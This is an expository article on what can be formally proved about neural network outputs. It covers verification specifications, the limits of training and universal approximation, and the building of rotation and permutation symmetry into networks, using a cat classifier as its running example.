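# Structural guarantees for neural network outputs: what can be proved, what can be built in, and where guarantees stop

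## Networks, inputs and what counts as a guarantee

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. A computer adjusts the weights over many rounds until the function gives good answers on a collection of examples. The resulting network often works very well, but nobody can say exactly what it will output for an input that nobody has tried. That hardly matters for film recommendations, but engineers want more than a good track record from a network that helps to steer an aircraft. A branch of computer science therefore tries to prove mathematically what a network can and cannot output.

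Some of these proofs take only a line or two of algebra, such as the proof that a standard image classifier returns a score between zero and one for any picture. Nobody has a comparable proof that the same classifier labels every photo of a cat "cat". Much of the difference depends on the set of inputs over which each statement has to hold, and on who defined that set.

### A cat classifier as arithmetic

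A colour photo 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so it is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. We can scale these to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). This size is common, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a standard language for posing questions about networks, uses it as its example of an image input. The classifier is a function $f$ that turns the list $x$ into a single number, the score for "cat". The label is "cat" if the score is at or above a threshold of 0.5.

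Inside, $f$ is a chain of simpler functions, the layers, each of which takes in the list of numbers that the previous layer put out. A typical layer first forms weighted sums,

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b,$$

where the $w$'s and $b$ are all weights, and then passes each sum through a fixed bend, the activation function. A very popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

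*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) begins with nearly the smallest possible network, $\max(0, 2x+1)$, which has one input and two weights. An input of 3 gives 7. An input of −2 gives −3, which the ReLU, the maximum with 0, turns into 0. Without the ReLU, a chain of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had. Real networks mostly repeat these same operations many more times. The network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which sorted photos into 1,000 classes, had 60 million weights.

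The weighted sum at the very end can come out as any number, say 2 or −340. To turn it into a score, designers commonly use the sigmoid function,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

which sends 2 to about 0.88 and −2 to about 0.12. With several classes to choose from, the usual last step is softmax, which takes one raw number $z_i$ for each class and returns

$$\mathrm{softmax}_i(z) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

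The scores for all the classes then add up to one. If the raw numbers are 2 for "cat" and 0 for "not cat", softmax gives "cat" a score of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, again about 0.88. With two classes, the two formulas are equivalent.

### Training lowers an average

Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights and $f_\theta$ for the network that has them. Training starts from a set of $m$ example photos $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ (1 for cat, 0 for anything else) and a loss function $L$, which measures how bad a score is in the light of the label. Squared error, $(f_\theta(x) - y)^2$, is a simple one. The aim is to find weights that make the average loss small:

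$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

The standard method is gradient descent. The computer starts from random weights, finds the direction in which the average loss falls fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats. In practice it estimates the direction from a random batch of examples at each step, because using all of them would take too long.

A network can have a low average error and still make a gross mistake. Suppose one network gives 999 out of 1,000 cat photos a score of 0.99 and the last one a score of 0.01, while another gives all 1,000 a score of 0.95. The first network is better by the training objective, because its average squared error is about 0.0011 and the second's is 0.0025, even though the second makes no mistakes. Albarghouthi notes that the standard objective also doesn't explicitly include robustness, which means keeping the output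 steady when the input changes slightly, and that networks trained this way generally aren't very robust. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that however well training works, it doesn't formally guarantee that the resulting behaviour is correct.

### Statements that begin with "for all"

A guarantee, in the strict sense, is a proved statement about every input in a stated set. Computer scientists call the condition that picks out the inputs the precondition, the condition on the outputs the postcondition, and the two together a specification. Manino and colleagues write it as

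$$x \in D_{\text{in}} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in D_{\text{out}}.$$

One of Albarghouthi's toy examples uses the function $x + 1$, with the precondition $x \le 0.1$ and the postcondition that the output is at most 1. An input of 0.1 gives 1.1, and one such counterexample is enough to make the specification false. With the narrower precondition $x \le 0$, the same function meets the same postcondition. So anyone who hears that a network is "provably" safe or accurate should look at the precondition first.

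*Spec2Weights* (2026) provides a less artificial case. It describes small networks whose weights a language model writes directly from a task description, with no training data. One network computes shortest paths, with a proof that its output is exact if and only if the distance is at most 4,096. This is a valid guarantee for a precisely defined range of inputs.

Tools that try to prove a property usually search for an input that violates it. In Roy and colleagues' query language, a query lists assertions, and the tool checks whether any input makes all of them true at once. To prove that every picture in some set scores at least 0.5 for "cat", an engineer therefore writes a query for a picture in the set that scores below 0.5. The property holds if the tool shows that no such picture exists. If there is one, the tool can return it as a counterexample.

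### Why a test score is something else

The usual evidence that a classifier works is its test score, the share of correct answers it gives on photos not used in training. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that their network's top choice was wrong on 39.7% of test images, a considerable improvement on earlier systems. Scores are far higher today, but even a score of 100% would cover only the images tested. If each of the 150,528 numbers in an input can take 256 values, as in an ordinary image file, the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits, so any test set contains only a negligible fraction of them.

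Near-perfect scores can also hide unreliability on inputs very close to the ones in the test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 large language models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted as passed only if the model got every version right on every repeated try. These general-purpose models are very different from a cat classifier, but a classifier's score can also drop when closely related inputs are counted together in this way. Even the stricter count covers only the questions in the test.

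If the set of allowed inputs is small enough to test every one, passing all the tests is a proof. *Spec2Weights* checks some of its networks this way. For larger sets, random sampling supports a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

### For all inputs, and for which weights?

"For all inputs" leaves open which network the statement is about. It may concern one trained network, with its weights fixed at particular values $\theta^*$:

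$$\text{for all } x \in D_{\text{in}}: \quad f_{\theta^*}(x) \in D_{\text{out}}.$$

Or it may concern every network of the same design, whatever its weights:

$$\text{for all } \theta \text{ and all } x \in D_{\text{in}}: \quad f_{\theta}(x) \in D_{\text{out}}.$$

In the second case the property holds by construction. *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (2026) points out that a proof about trained weights covers only those weights, so the checking program has to run again after every retraining, whereas a property of the architecture needs no new check. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves a by-construction result for a layer that computes an equilibrium. The layer keeps a certain monotone behaviour at every step of training, under any optimiser, loss or dataset. For this to hold, the designer must ensure in advance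 that every permitted weight setting keeps one quantity positive and one function within a prescribed class.

Some guarantees cover more than one network but far fewer than all networks. Stored weights can change after training because of hardware faults, attacks that flip bits in memory, or quantisation (rounding weights to fewer digits to save space). *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers specifications that allow each weight to change by up to a small limit. Such a guarantee has to hold for every input in the set and every combination of weights within those limits.

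### Verifiers, sound and complete

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a specification and tries either to prove the specification or to find a counterexample. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in a finite amount of time. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also allows a sound verifier to raise false alarms by rejecting networks that satisfy the specification. Under both definitions, a sound verifier never certifies a false property.

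Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, since it never certifies anything. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) defines a complete verifier, for the type of property it studies, as one that never returns "unknown" and never returns a mistaken "false". A program that always returns "true" meets that definition. A guarantee requires soundness, because an unsound verifier can certify a classifier that fails. A sound but incomplete verifier can still provide guarantees, though it wastes some effort and leaves some true properties unproved.

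### Inputs close to a given photo

The most common precondition in this field is a norm ball: all inputs within a fixed numerical distance $\epsilon$ of a given input $c$,

$$\{x : \|x - c\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

The two most common measures of distance are the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the list, and the $\ell_2$ norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms allow quite different pictures. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 around a cat photo lets each of the 150,528 numbers change independently by up to 0.1, and if they all change by that much, the $\ell_2$ distance is about 39. An $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1 lets one value change from fully dark to fully bright, or all of them shift by about 0.0026 each. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1 is useless as a precondition because it contains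 every possible picture.

A norm ball is attractive because it has an exact definition that needs no judgement about what a picture shows. For the same reason, it can exclude pictures that show the same thing. Rotating a photo of a cat by a few degrees doesn't change the cat, but it greatly changes the pixel values along every edge in the picture, so the rotated photo will usually lie well outside any small ball around the original.

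### Range, relation and meaning

The properties that people would like to guarantee for the cat classifier differ in what someone has to define before a proof can start.

A range property constrains only the output, as in "the score lies between zero and one". The precondition here is empty, since any list of 150,528 numbers is allowed as input, and the postcondition mentions only the score.

A relational property compares outputs with each other. An example is that the score stays the same when the photo turns by 90 degrees. If $R$ is the quarter turn, this means $f(Rx) = f(x)$ for all $x$, including pure noise. The statement is exact because a quarter turn only moves the numbers in the list to new places. Checking such a property on a trained network means running the network twice in the same query. The first version of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input, so users had to merge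 two copies into a single file. The version by Roy and colleagues lets them declare the second copy as equal to the first, which also helps with properties such as monotonicity (a larger house should not get a lower predicted price).

A semantic property ties the output to what the input means. "Every cat photo gets the label 'cat'" has the same logical form as the others:

$$\text{for all } x \in \text{Cats}: \quad f(x) \ge 0.5.$$

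The postcondition is trivial to write, but nobody knows how to define the set Cats mathematically. Albarghouthi remarks that this is why deep learning is used for such tasks. Structural properties are the relational and semantic ones, which concern how outputs relate to one another or what the input depicts.

Robustness inside a norm ball shares features with both. It is formally relational because it requires every picture near $c$ to get the same label as $c$. But if a person has confirmed that $c$ shows a cat, and the classifier labels $c$ correctly, then a proof of robustness also shows that every picture in the ball gets the label "cat". This extends the person's judgement of $c$ to the other pictures in the ball, on the assumption that they still show a cat.

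## Why the range of the output is guaranteed and the right label is not

The proof that a cat score lies between zero and one uses only the last step of the network, where the sigmoid or softmax turns raw numbers into scores. It takes one line for each:

$$e^{-z} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; 1 + e^{-z} > 1 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 < \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} < 1$$

$$0 < e^{z_i} < \sum_k e^{z_k} \;\Rightarrow\; 0 < \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} < 1$$

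Both lines hold for all real numbers, though the second assumes at least two classes. The weights and the picture can affect the score only through the raw numbers, so no weights or input can make the score fall outside the range.

### What the range leaves open

The proof does not show that a score of 0.98 means a 98% chance of being right. Suppose every weight in the last layer is zero except the constant $b$, which is 3.9. The network then gives every picture a score of 0.98. If half the pictures show cats, its label is right half the time. Whether scores match actual frequencies, a property called calibration, depends on the weights and the input pictures.

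Rounding also weakens the guarantee slightly. Mathematically, the sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* that a computed sigmoid can be exactly 0 when its input is negative enough. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a raw number of −340 gives exactly 0, and a raw number of 18 gives exactly 1. If an earlier layer produces numbers too large to store, the computer may add infinity to minus infinity, which gives a special value that means "not a number". So in practice the score lies between 0 and 1 inclusive, provided that nothing overflows along the way.

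### The argument from flexibility

The constant network also shows that the design alone can't guarantee the label. With $b = -3.9$, every picture scores 0.02, cats included. One might still hope that this is a silly special case, and that some weaker but useful property of the labels comes free with the design. A more general argument suggests otherwise:

1. A property that holds by construction must hold for every setting of the weights.
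2. With suitable weights, a flexible architecture can give almost any scores to a finite collection of pictures.
3. So the only properties that come free are those that all these assignments of scores have in common.
4. Training settles the outputs at the examples, and proves nothing about the pictures in between.

The first step is just the definition of "by construction". The second needs a theorem, and the most direct one is in Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They proved that a network with two layers, ReLU activations and $2n + d$ weights can produce any outputs whatsoever on $n$ different inputs of $d$ numbers each. The network has the form

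$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(0,\; a \cdot x - b_j),$$

where $a$ is a list of $d$ weights and $a \cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the input. Choose $a$ so that every photo gets a different value $t = a \cdot x$, which almost any choice will do. Then sort the photos by $t$ and place one threshold $b_j$ in front of each. The first photo activates only the first ReLU, the second photo activates the first two, and so on. We can therefore pick $w_1$ to make the first output right, then $w_2$ to make the second right without disturbing the first, and carry on to the end.

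Suppose three photos have $t = 1, 2, 3$, the thresholds are 0, 1 and 2, and we want raw outputs of 4, −4 and 4. The sigmoid turns these into scores of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.98. The first photo requires $w_1 = 4$. The second requires $2w_1 + w_2 = -4$, so $w_2 = -12$. The third requires $3w_1 + 2w_2 + w_3 = 4$, so $w_3 = 16$. The method works whether all three photos show cats or all three show teapots.

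Giving every training image an arbitrary score also takes relatively few weights. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, has 1,281,167 training images in the version that Zhang and colleagues used, with 150,528 numbers per photo. About 2.7 million weights are enough to give each of these images any score we like, and the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues had 60 million.

### Universal approximation, with its conditions

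A better-known result covers whole regions of inputs. The universal approximation theorem dates from 1989, and Kidger and Lyons (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*, state it in a sharp form. Let $K$ be a compact set of inputs, which here means closed and bounded, and let the activation function be continuous. Consider networks with one hidden layer of any width. Then for every continuous function $g$ on $K$ and every $\epsilon > 0$ there is such a network with

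$$|f_\theta(x) - g(x)| < \epsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in K,$$

if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial.

Each condition matters. The set of all pictures with values from 0 to 1 is compact, so the cat classifier meets that condition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous, and that many of the proofs that construct the network rely on this. The target function must also be continuous. This excludes a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of "cat" but allows one that climbs steeply across a narrow gap. Polynomial activations fail because a network with one hidden layer of them, however wide, can only produce polynomials of limited degree.

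Width is the most demanding condition to meet. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) notes that the number of hidden units needed can be arbitrarily large. Kidger and Lyons proved a corresponding result for networks that are deep rather than wide, in which each hidden layer needs only $n + m + 2$ units for $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs. For the cat classifier, that is 150,531 units per layer, with no limit on the number of layers.

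Below a certain width, networks do lose this flexibility. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018) considers fully connected networks in which no hidden layer is wider than the input. With common activations such as the ReLU and the sigmoid, these networks cannot approximate a function whose decision boundary includes a closed, bounded surface, such as a sphere around a cluster of cat pictures, however many layers they have. Every connected piece of their decision boundary must extend to infinity. The design guarantees this property, but it is of little use for getting the labels right. Johnson notes that any labelling of separate points can be extended to a function that obeys the restriction, so the restriction rules out no labelling of a finite collection of photos.

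These theorems assume exact arithmetic, but Park and colleagues showed that their conclusion survives rounding for most practical activations. Even with rounding, four-layer networks using ReLU, sigmoid or any of many other activations can exactly reproduce every function whose inputs and outputs are numbers the computer can store. Cosine is an exception because, over a wide enough range of inputs, cosine networks cannot distinguish zero from the smallest positive number the computer can store.

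A network design of fixed size cannot produce every labelling of a large enough set of pictures. Sixty million weights of 32 bits each make 1.92 billion bits, so there are at most $2^{1.92 \text{ billion}}$ different networks of that design. A set of $n$ pictures has $2^n$ possible labellings with "cat" and "not cat", so once $n$ exceeds 1.92 billion, there are more labellings than networks. But nobody has found a useful statement about cats among the resulting restrictions, and "every cat photo gets the label 'cat'" can't be one of them, because the design always includes the constant network with a score of 0.02.

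If a collection of photos is small enough that the network can give them any combination of scores within its output range, that range is the only guarantee that holds for every setting of the weights. "Photos A and B get the same label" is false for some setting, and so is "photo A scores at least 0.5". A designer who wants a stronger guarantee has to remove functions from the family in advance, for instance by building in a symmetry or forcing the outputs to meet a constraint.

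### What training settles

Training selects one network from the family, and it does so by looking at the examples. In the three-photo network above, a fourth photo with $t = 2.5$ gets a raw output of 0 and a score of 0.5. Now add three more ReLUs:

$$h\,\big[\max(0, t - 2.2) - 2\max(0, t - 2.5) + \max(0, t - 2.8)\big].$$

This term is zero everywhere except between 2.2 and 2.8, where it forms a triangular bump of height $0.3h$. The outputs for the three training photos don't change, so neither does the training loss. The fourth photo scores 0.98 with $h = 13$ and 0.02 with $h = -13$, so a network that fits the examples perfectly can give it either score.

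Large networks used in practice have this freedom too, and gradient descent can exploit it. Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, replaced all the training labels with random ones, and trained standard image networks with the usual settings. One network with about 1.6 million weights matched 100% of the random labels but scored 9.8% on new photos, about what guessing would give. The same design trained on the true labels also reached 100% on the training photos, and scored between 86% and 89% on new ones. A network's usefulness therefore cannot be judged from its training accuracy alone. On ImageNet, a network matched 95.2% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

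Fitting the training and test sets perfectly does not guarantee that a network gives correct labels near the training examples. *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (Thesing, Antun and Hansen, 2019) presents a theorem by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlacic about specially constructed tasks in which the correct label stays constant around every example. For any choice of layer sizes and any distance $\epsilon > 0$, there are training and test sets on which some network achieves the lowest possible loss and labels every example in both sets correctly, yet gives wrong answers within $\epsilon$ of a training example. The theorem only establishes that such networks exist, and gradient descent might never find one.

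### The objection that trained weights are not arbitrary

One objection to the flexibility argument is that it is about networks that never occur, since nobody deploys a network with weights picked by an adversary. Gradient descent starts from small random weights, moves in small steps, and clearly favours some functions over others. Otherwise the CIFAR-10 network, which was able to memorise nonsense, would not have got 86% or more of the new photos right.

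In simple cases, the preference can be proved. Zhang and colleagues consider a model that is a single weighted sum with more weights than examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. If the weights start at zero, every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of some example, so the final weights are a combination of the examples. Only one such combination fits all the labels, and it is the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the one closest to zero in straight-line distance.

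But a small norm is a poor guide to accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the smallest-norm solution had a norm of about 220 and an error of 1.2%. With preprocessed images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. So even when mathematicians know exactly which solution gradient descent will find, they can't infer from this how accurate it will be.

There are partial results for actual networks. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient descent can learn a broad class of smooth functions with a two-layer ReLU network, and gives a measure that clearly separates true labels from random ones. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (2019) bounds the expected share of wrong labels for deep ReLU networks.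 These results help explain the success of deep learning, but they concern averages over a source of data. If the expected error is 1%, the network may still mislabel one photo in a hundred, and the result doesn't identify which one.

The objection is therefore right about what usually happens, and it explains why people find classifiers useful. But we know mostly from observation that gradient descent tends to find good functions, and no theorem guarantees that the resulting classifier will label every cat photo correctly.

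### How far learned invariance reaches

Trained networks can change their label for a picture after a change that no person can see, so gradient descent does not reliably find functions that respect the picture's meaning. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested the effect of one-pixel shifts on 1,000 random ImageNet photos. They used six well-known convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole picture. When they shrank each photo, placed it on a larger background and moved it by one pixel, the top label changed up to 30% of the time. With ordinary crops, like those used in training, the figure was between 5% and 14%. They applied the same kind of shift to every photo rather than searching for one that would fool the network, as an attacker would.

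This was surprising because many people had assumed that both the design and the training took care of shifts. The design falls short because most such networks skip positions between layers to save computing time. Imagine a filter that responds only when an ear is exactly in the centre of its view. If the next layer keeps only every second position, the response disappears whenever the ear sits on an odd pixel. In one of the networks, the skips add up to a factor of 60, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 shifts. (A network that skips nothing can be invariant by construction, at a considerable cost in computing.)

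Training falls short for a reason closer to the flexibility argument. The networks had seen randomly shifted crops of each training photo, but as Azulay and Weiss observe, the training loss rewards invariance only on those photos, which are far from a random sample of possible pictures. Nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet, for example, appear as centred close-ups of the face. The networks' sensitivity to a one-pixel shift was close to zero for photos that closely resembled training images, but it approached 30% for unusual ones, such as a dog at a distance among other objects.

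These networks are old, but *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still handle small realistic transformations poorly. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) argues that convolutional networks can learn to be invariant to translation.

The most capable systems of 2026 are far more reliable but still uneven. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam got nearly every question right on a single try. On the stricter count by Kelly and colleagues, across repeated tries and close variants, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could answer the questions but did not do so consistently. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One sample question shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising.

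Two things limit the comparison with a cat classifier. First, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on a second try, whereas a classifier normally gives the same picture the same score. Only the inconsistency across variants carries over. Second, Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than on easy questions in general. The gap is also shrinking. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by frontier models over the preceding six months, but this better record does not yet guarantee correct answers on all inputs.

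### False structures

Thesing and colleagues propose that a classifier trained to recognize cats learns a "false structure", a different rule that happens to give the right answers on the training data. They imagine a woman in a foreign country learning the local word for "fire truck" from pictures. Every picture of a fire truck also contains a small horizontal blue line, and no other picture does. She may conclude that the word means "fire truck", "blue line" or "line", and she can't tell from the pictures which is right.

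In their definition, slightly simplified, $f$ is the correct rule on a set $M$ of possible inputs and $T$ is the training set. A rule $g$ is a false structure if

$$g(x) = f(x) \text{ for all } x \in T, \quad \text{but} \quad g(x) \ne f(x) \text{ for some } x \in M \setminus T.$$

The flexibility argument implies that networks can represent such rules. Thesing and colleagues also conjecture that current training leads to them, because the false rule is simpler than the true one and takes fewer examples to learn. The false rule agrees with the true one often enough to produce high test scores, but it is unstable, so tiny changes to the input flip the label.

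In one of their experiments, a network had to tell horizontal from vertical light stripes in grey images of 32 by 32 pixels. They brightened every pixel by 0.01 in the images with vertical stripes and darkened every pixel by 0.01 in those with horizontal stripes, on a scale where black is about 0 and white about 1. The change is too small to see, but it affects the sum of all the pixels. A stripe three pixels wide contributes 96 to that sum, and the change moves it to 106.24 for vertical stripes and 85.76 for horizontal ones. A network can therefore classify every training image correctly by checking whether the sum exceeds 96, without using the direction of the stripes.

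After training on 60 such images, the network labelled 1,000 similar test images with 100% accuracy. On 1,000 images that looked the same but had the brightness shifts swapped, its accuracy was 0%. The researchers could not say exactly which rule it had learned. With smaller shifts, the accuracies were 98.5% and 0.6%, which doesn't fit a rule that tests only the pixel sum. They ran the training a few times to get a clean result, because it sometimes produced a slightly different rule.

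In a second experiment relevant to the objection about gradient descent, the algorithm did favour a simple function, but it was the wrong one. The researchers proved that their chosen design included a network that was both accurate and stable on the task. But when the training data included a tiny number that gave away the answer alongside the real input, gradient descent produced a network that relied on that number, both with 7 examples and with 5,000. Without the number, 5,000 examples were too few to learn the true rule, but 10,000 were enough.

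The researchers planted these shortcuts deliberately, so the experiments show that false structures can arise, not that they are common in ordinary cat photos. Thesing and colleagues accept that standard mathematics can't prove their conjecture, since real training finds only approximate solutions, and they compare it to a postulate in physics that gains support from experiments. The results on one-pixel shifts are consistent with it. But even if the conjecture were false, the right label would not be guaranteed, because a network that relied on whiskers and pointy ears would still come without a proof that it recognises every cat. Proving that a network has avoided every false structure would require comparing it with the correct rule $f$, which can be stated in a sentence for the stripes but which nobody has managed to write down for cats.

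## Symmetry built into the network

Nobody can write down the complete rule for recognising cats, but some parts of it are easy to state. Turning a photo on its side doesn't change what it shows, so the network's cat score should stay the same. A designer can build this property into the network so that it holds for every picture and every setting of the weights.

### Groups, invariance and equivariance

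The proofs work when the transformations form a group. This means that applying any two in sequence gives a transformation that is also in the set, and that each has an inverse in the set that undoes it (Cohen and Welling, 2016, *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*). The four rotations of a square photo by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group in which, for example, the 270-degree turn undoes the 90-degree turn. Adding mirror images makes a group of eight. The whole-pixel shifts of an endless grid also form a group.

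Write $gx$ for the picture $x$ after the transformation $g$. A function $f$ is invariant under a group $G$ if

$$f(gx) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } g \in G \text{ and all } x,$$

and equivariant if

$$f(gx) = g\,f(x) \quad \text{for all } g \in G \text{ and all } x.$$

In the second equation, the $g$ on the right transforms the output, which may be a different kind of object from the input. Invariance is the special case in which $g$ does not change the output.

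A classifier should be invariant to quarter turns because a cat on its side is still a cat. Segmentation, which labels every pixel, should be equivariant, so that the outline of the cat turns with the photo. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes networks of both types for microscope images of tissue, which have no natural orientation. Whether such a network is invariant or equivariant depends only on how its last layer combines its inputs.

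Invariance does not guarantee that the output is correct. For example, a network that gives every picture a score of 0.98 is invariant under every group of transformations.

### Averaging over the group

The simplest construction works with any network $f$. Run it on every transformed copy of the picture and average the results, as Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021) write in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*:

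$$F(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(g^{-1}x),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of transformations in the group. To prove that $F$ is invariant, transform the input by any $h$ in the group and substitute $k = h^{-1}g$:

$$F(hx) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(g^{-1}hx) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k \in G} f(k^{-1}x) = F(x).$$

The substitution is allowed because, in a group, $k$ runs through every transformation exactly once as $g$ does, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. For an equivariant output, the formula transforms each result back before averaging, so the terms are $g f(g^{-1}x)$.

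Suppose a classifier gives the four quarter turns of a photo scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels the first three "cat" and the last one "not cat". The average score is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. If we start with the photo turned by 90 degrees, the same scores appear in a different order, 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, so the average is still 0.6. If we classify by the average, all four turns get the label "cat".

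If the photo shows a teapot, all four labels are now wrong, whereas the original network got one right. Averaging can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A cat photo that scores 0.9 upright and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 in the other turns averages 0.4, so the averaged network misses the cat in every position, including upright, where the original network was right. The averaged network is exactly invariant in all of these cases.

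Averaging leaves a function unchanged if it is already invariant, so it doesn't rule out any invariant function. For other functions, *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) notes that averaging gives the closest equivariant function in squared difference. The flexibility argument therefore still applies to photos that are not turns of each other. For any labelling of a finite collection of such photos, some network gives each photo's desired score to all four of its turns. Averaging leaves those scores unchanged, so the symmetric design can still produce every such labelling.

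The drawback of averaging is that the network must run once for each transformation. Four quarter turns take four runs, which is often acceptable. But a list of 100 points has 100! possible orders, a number with 158 digits, and an object in space has infinitely many rotations. Averaging over a random sample of these transformations takes less computation, but as Puny and colleagues point out, the symmetry is then no longer exact.

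### Sharing weights

A second construction puts the symmetry into each layer by forcing some of the weights to be equal. The convolutional networks of the previous section already do this for shifts, by using the same small filter $\psi$ at every position. Cohen and Welling extended the idea by turning the filter as well as sliding it. If $x(h)$ is the value of the picture at position $h$, the layer computes

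$$(x \star \psi)(g) = \sum_h x(h)\,\psi(g^{-1}h)$$

for every combination $g$ of a shift and a quarter turn. Each filter therefore produces four maps of responses, one for each orientation, from a single set of weights.

Now transform the picture by $u$, which moves the value at $u^{-1}h$ to position $h$. Replacing $h$ by $uh$ in the sum gives

$$\sum_h x(u^{-1}h)\,\psi(g^{-1}h) = \sum_h x(h)\,\psi(g^{-1}uh) = (x \star \psi)(u^{-1}g).$$

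When the image is rotated, the layer produces the same set of responses in new places. For example, if an upright ear triggers the upright copy of an ear filter, the same ear on its side triggers the sideways copy equally strongly. The ReLU acts on each number separately, so applying it before or after the move gives the same result. A stack of such layers is therefore equivariant, and taking the maximum or average of all the responses at the end makes the score invariant.

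If a network discards the orientation after every layer, later layers can't tell whether the ears and the nose were turned the same way. Cohen and Welling compared three networks with about the same number of weights on randomly rotated handwritten digits. The error rate was 5.03% for an ordinary convolutional network, 3.21% for one that discarded the orientation after each layer, and 2.28% for one that kept it until the end.

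Weight sharing also works for inputs with no natural order, such as the points that a laser scanner records from the surface of an object. In *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017), the network has the form

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big).$$

One small network $\phi$ processes each element separately, and a second network $\rho$ processes the sum of the results. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so neither does the output. Zaheer and colleagues also proved that if the elements come from a countable collection, every function that doesn't depend on order has this form for some $\phi$ and $\rho$. For uncountable collections, such as the real numbers, they proved this only for sets of a fixed size.

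If there should be one output for each element, the layer has to be equivariant instead. Consider a layer that multiplies a list of $M$ numbers by a table of weights $\Theta$ and then applies an activation function to each result. Reordering the list must have the same effect before and after the layer. This requires $\Theta_{ij}$ to stay the same when we relabel the positions $i$ and $j$ in any way. Relabelling can carry any entry on the diagonal to any other on the diagonal, and any entry off it to any other off it, so only two different values are possible:

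$$\Theta = \lambda I + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}.$$

The layer multiplies each number in the list by $\lambda$ and adds $\gamma$ times the sum of the list. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the list (1, 2, 3) becomes (8, 10, 12). Reordering the input to (3, 1, 2) reorders the output in the same way, to (12, 8, 10). For a list of 100 numbers, the layer has two weights instead of the 10,000 in an unrestricted table.

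Zaheer and colleagues trained a network to add up handwritten digits from sets of at most ten images, then tested it on sets of up to 50. The network gives exactly the same total for every order of the images, and it did much better than networks that read the digits in sequence. But its totals for large sets were often wrong. A good classifier misreads about 1% of single digits, so a set of 50 contains at least one misread digit about 40% of the time, and the observed error rate was close to that.

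### Moving every input to a standard pose

The third construction, canonicalisation, transforms each input to a standard pose before the network processes it. Let $y(x)$ be the standard version of $x$. It must be one of the transformed copies of $x$, and all the copies must have the same standard version, so that $y(gx) = y(x)$. The proof of invariance is then immediate:

$$f(y(gx)) = f(y(x)).$$

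This takes only one run of the network. For a list of numbers whose order doesn't matter, we can sort the list. For a cloud of points whose location doesn't matter, we can shift the whole cloud so that its first point is at the origin.

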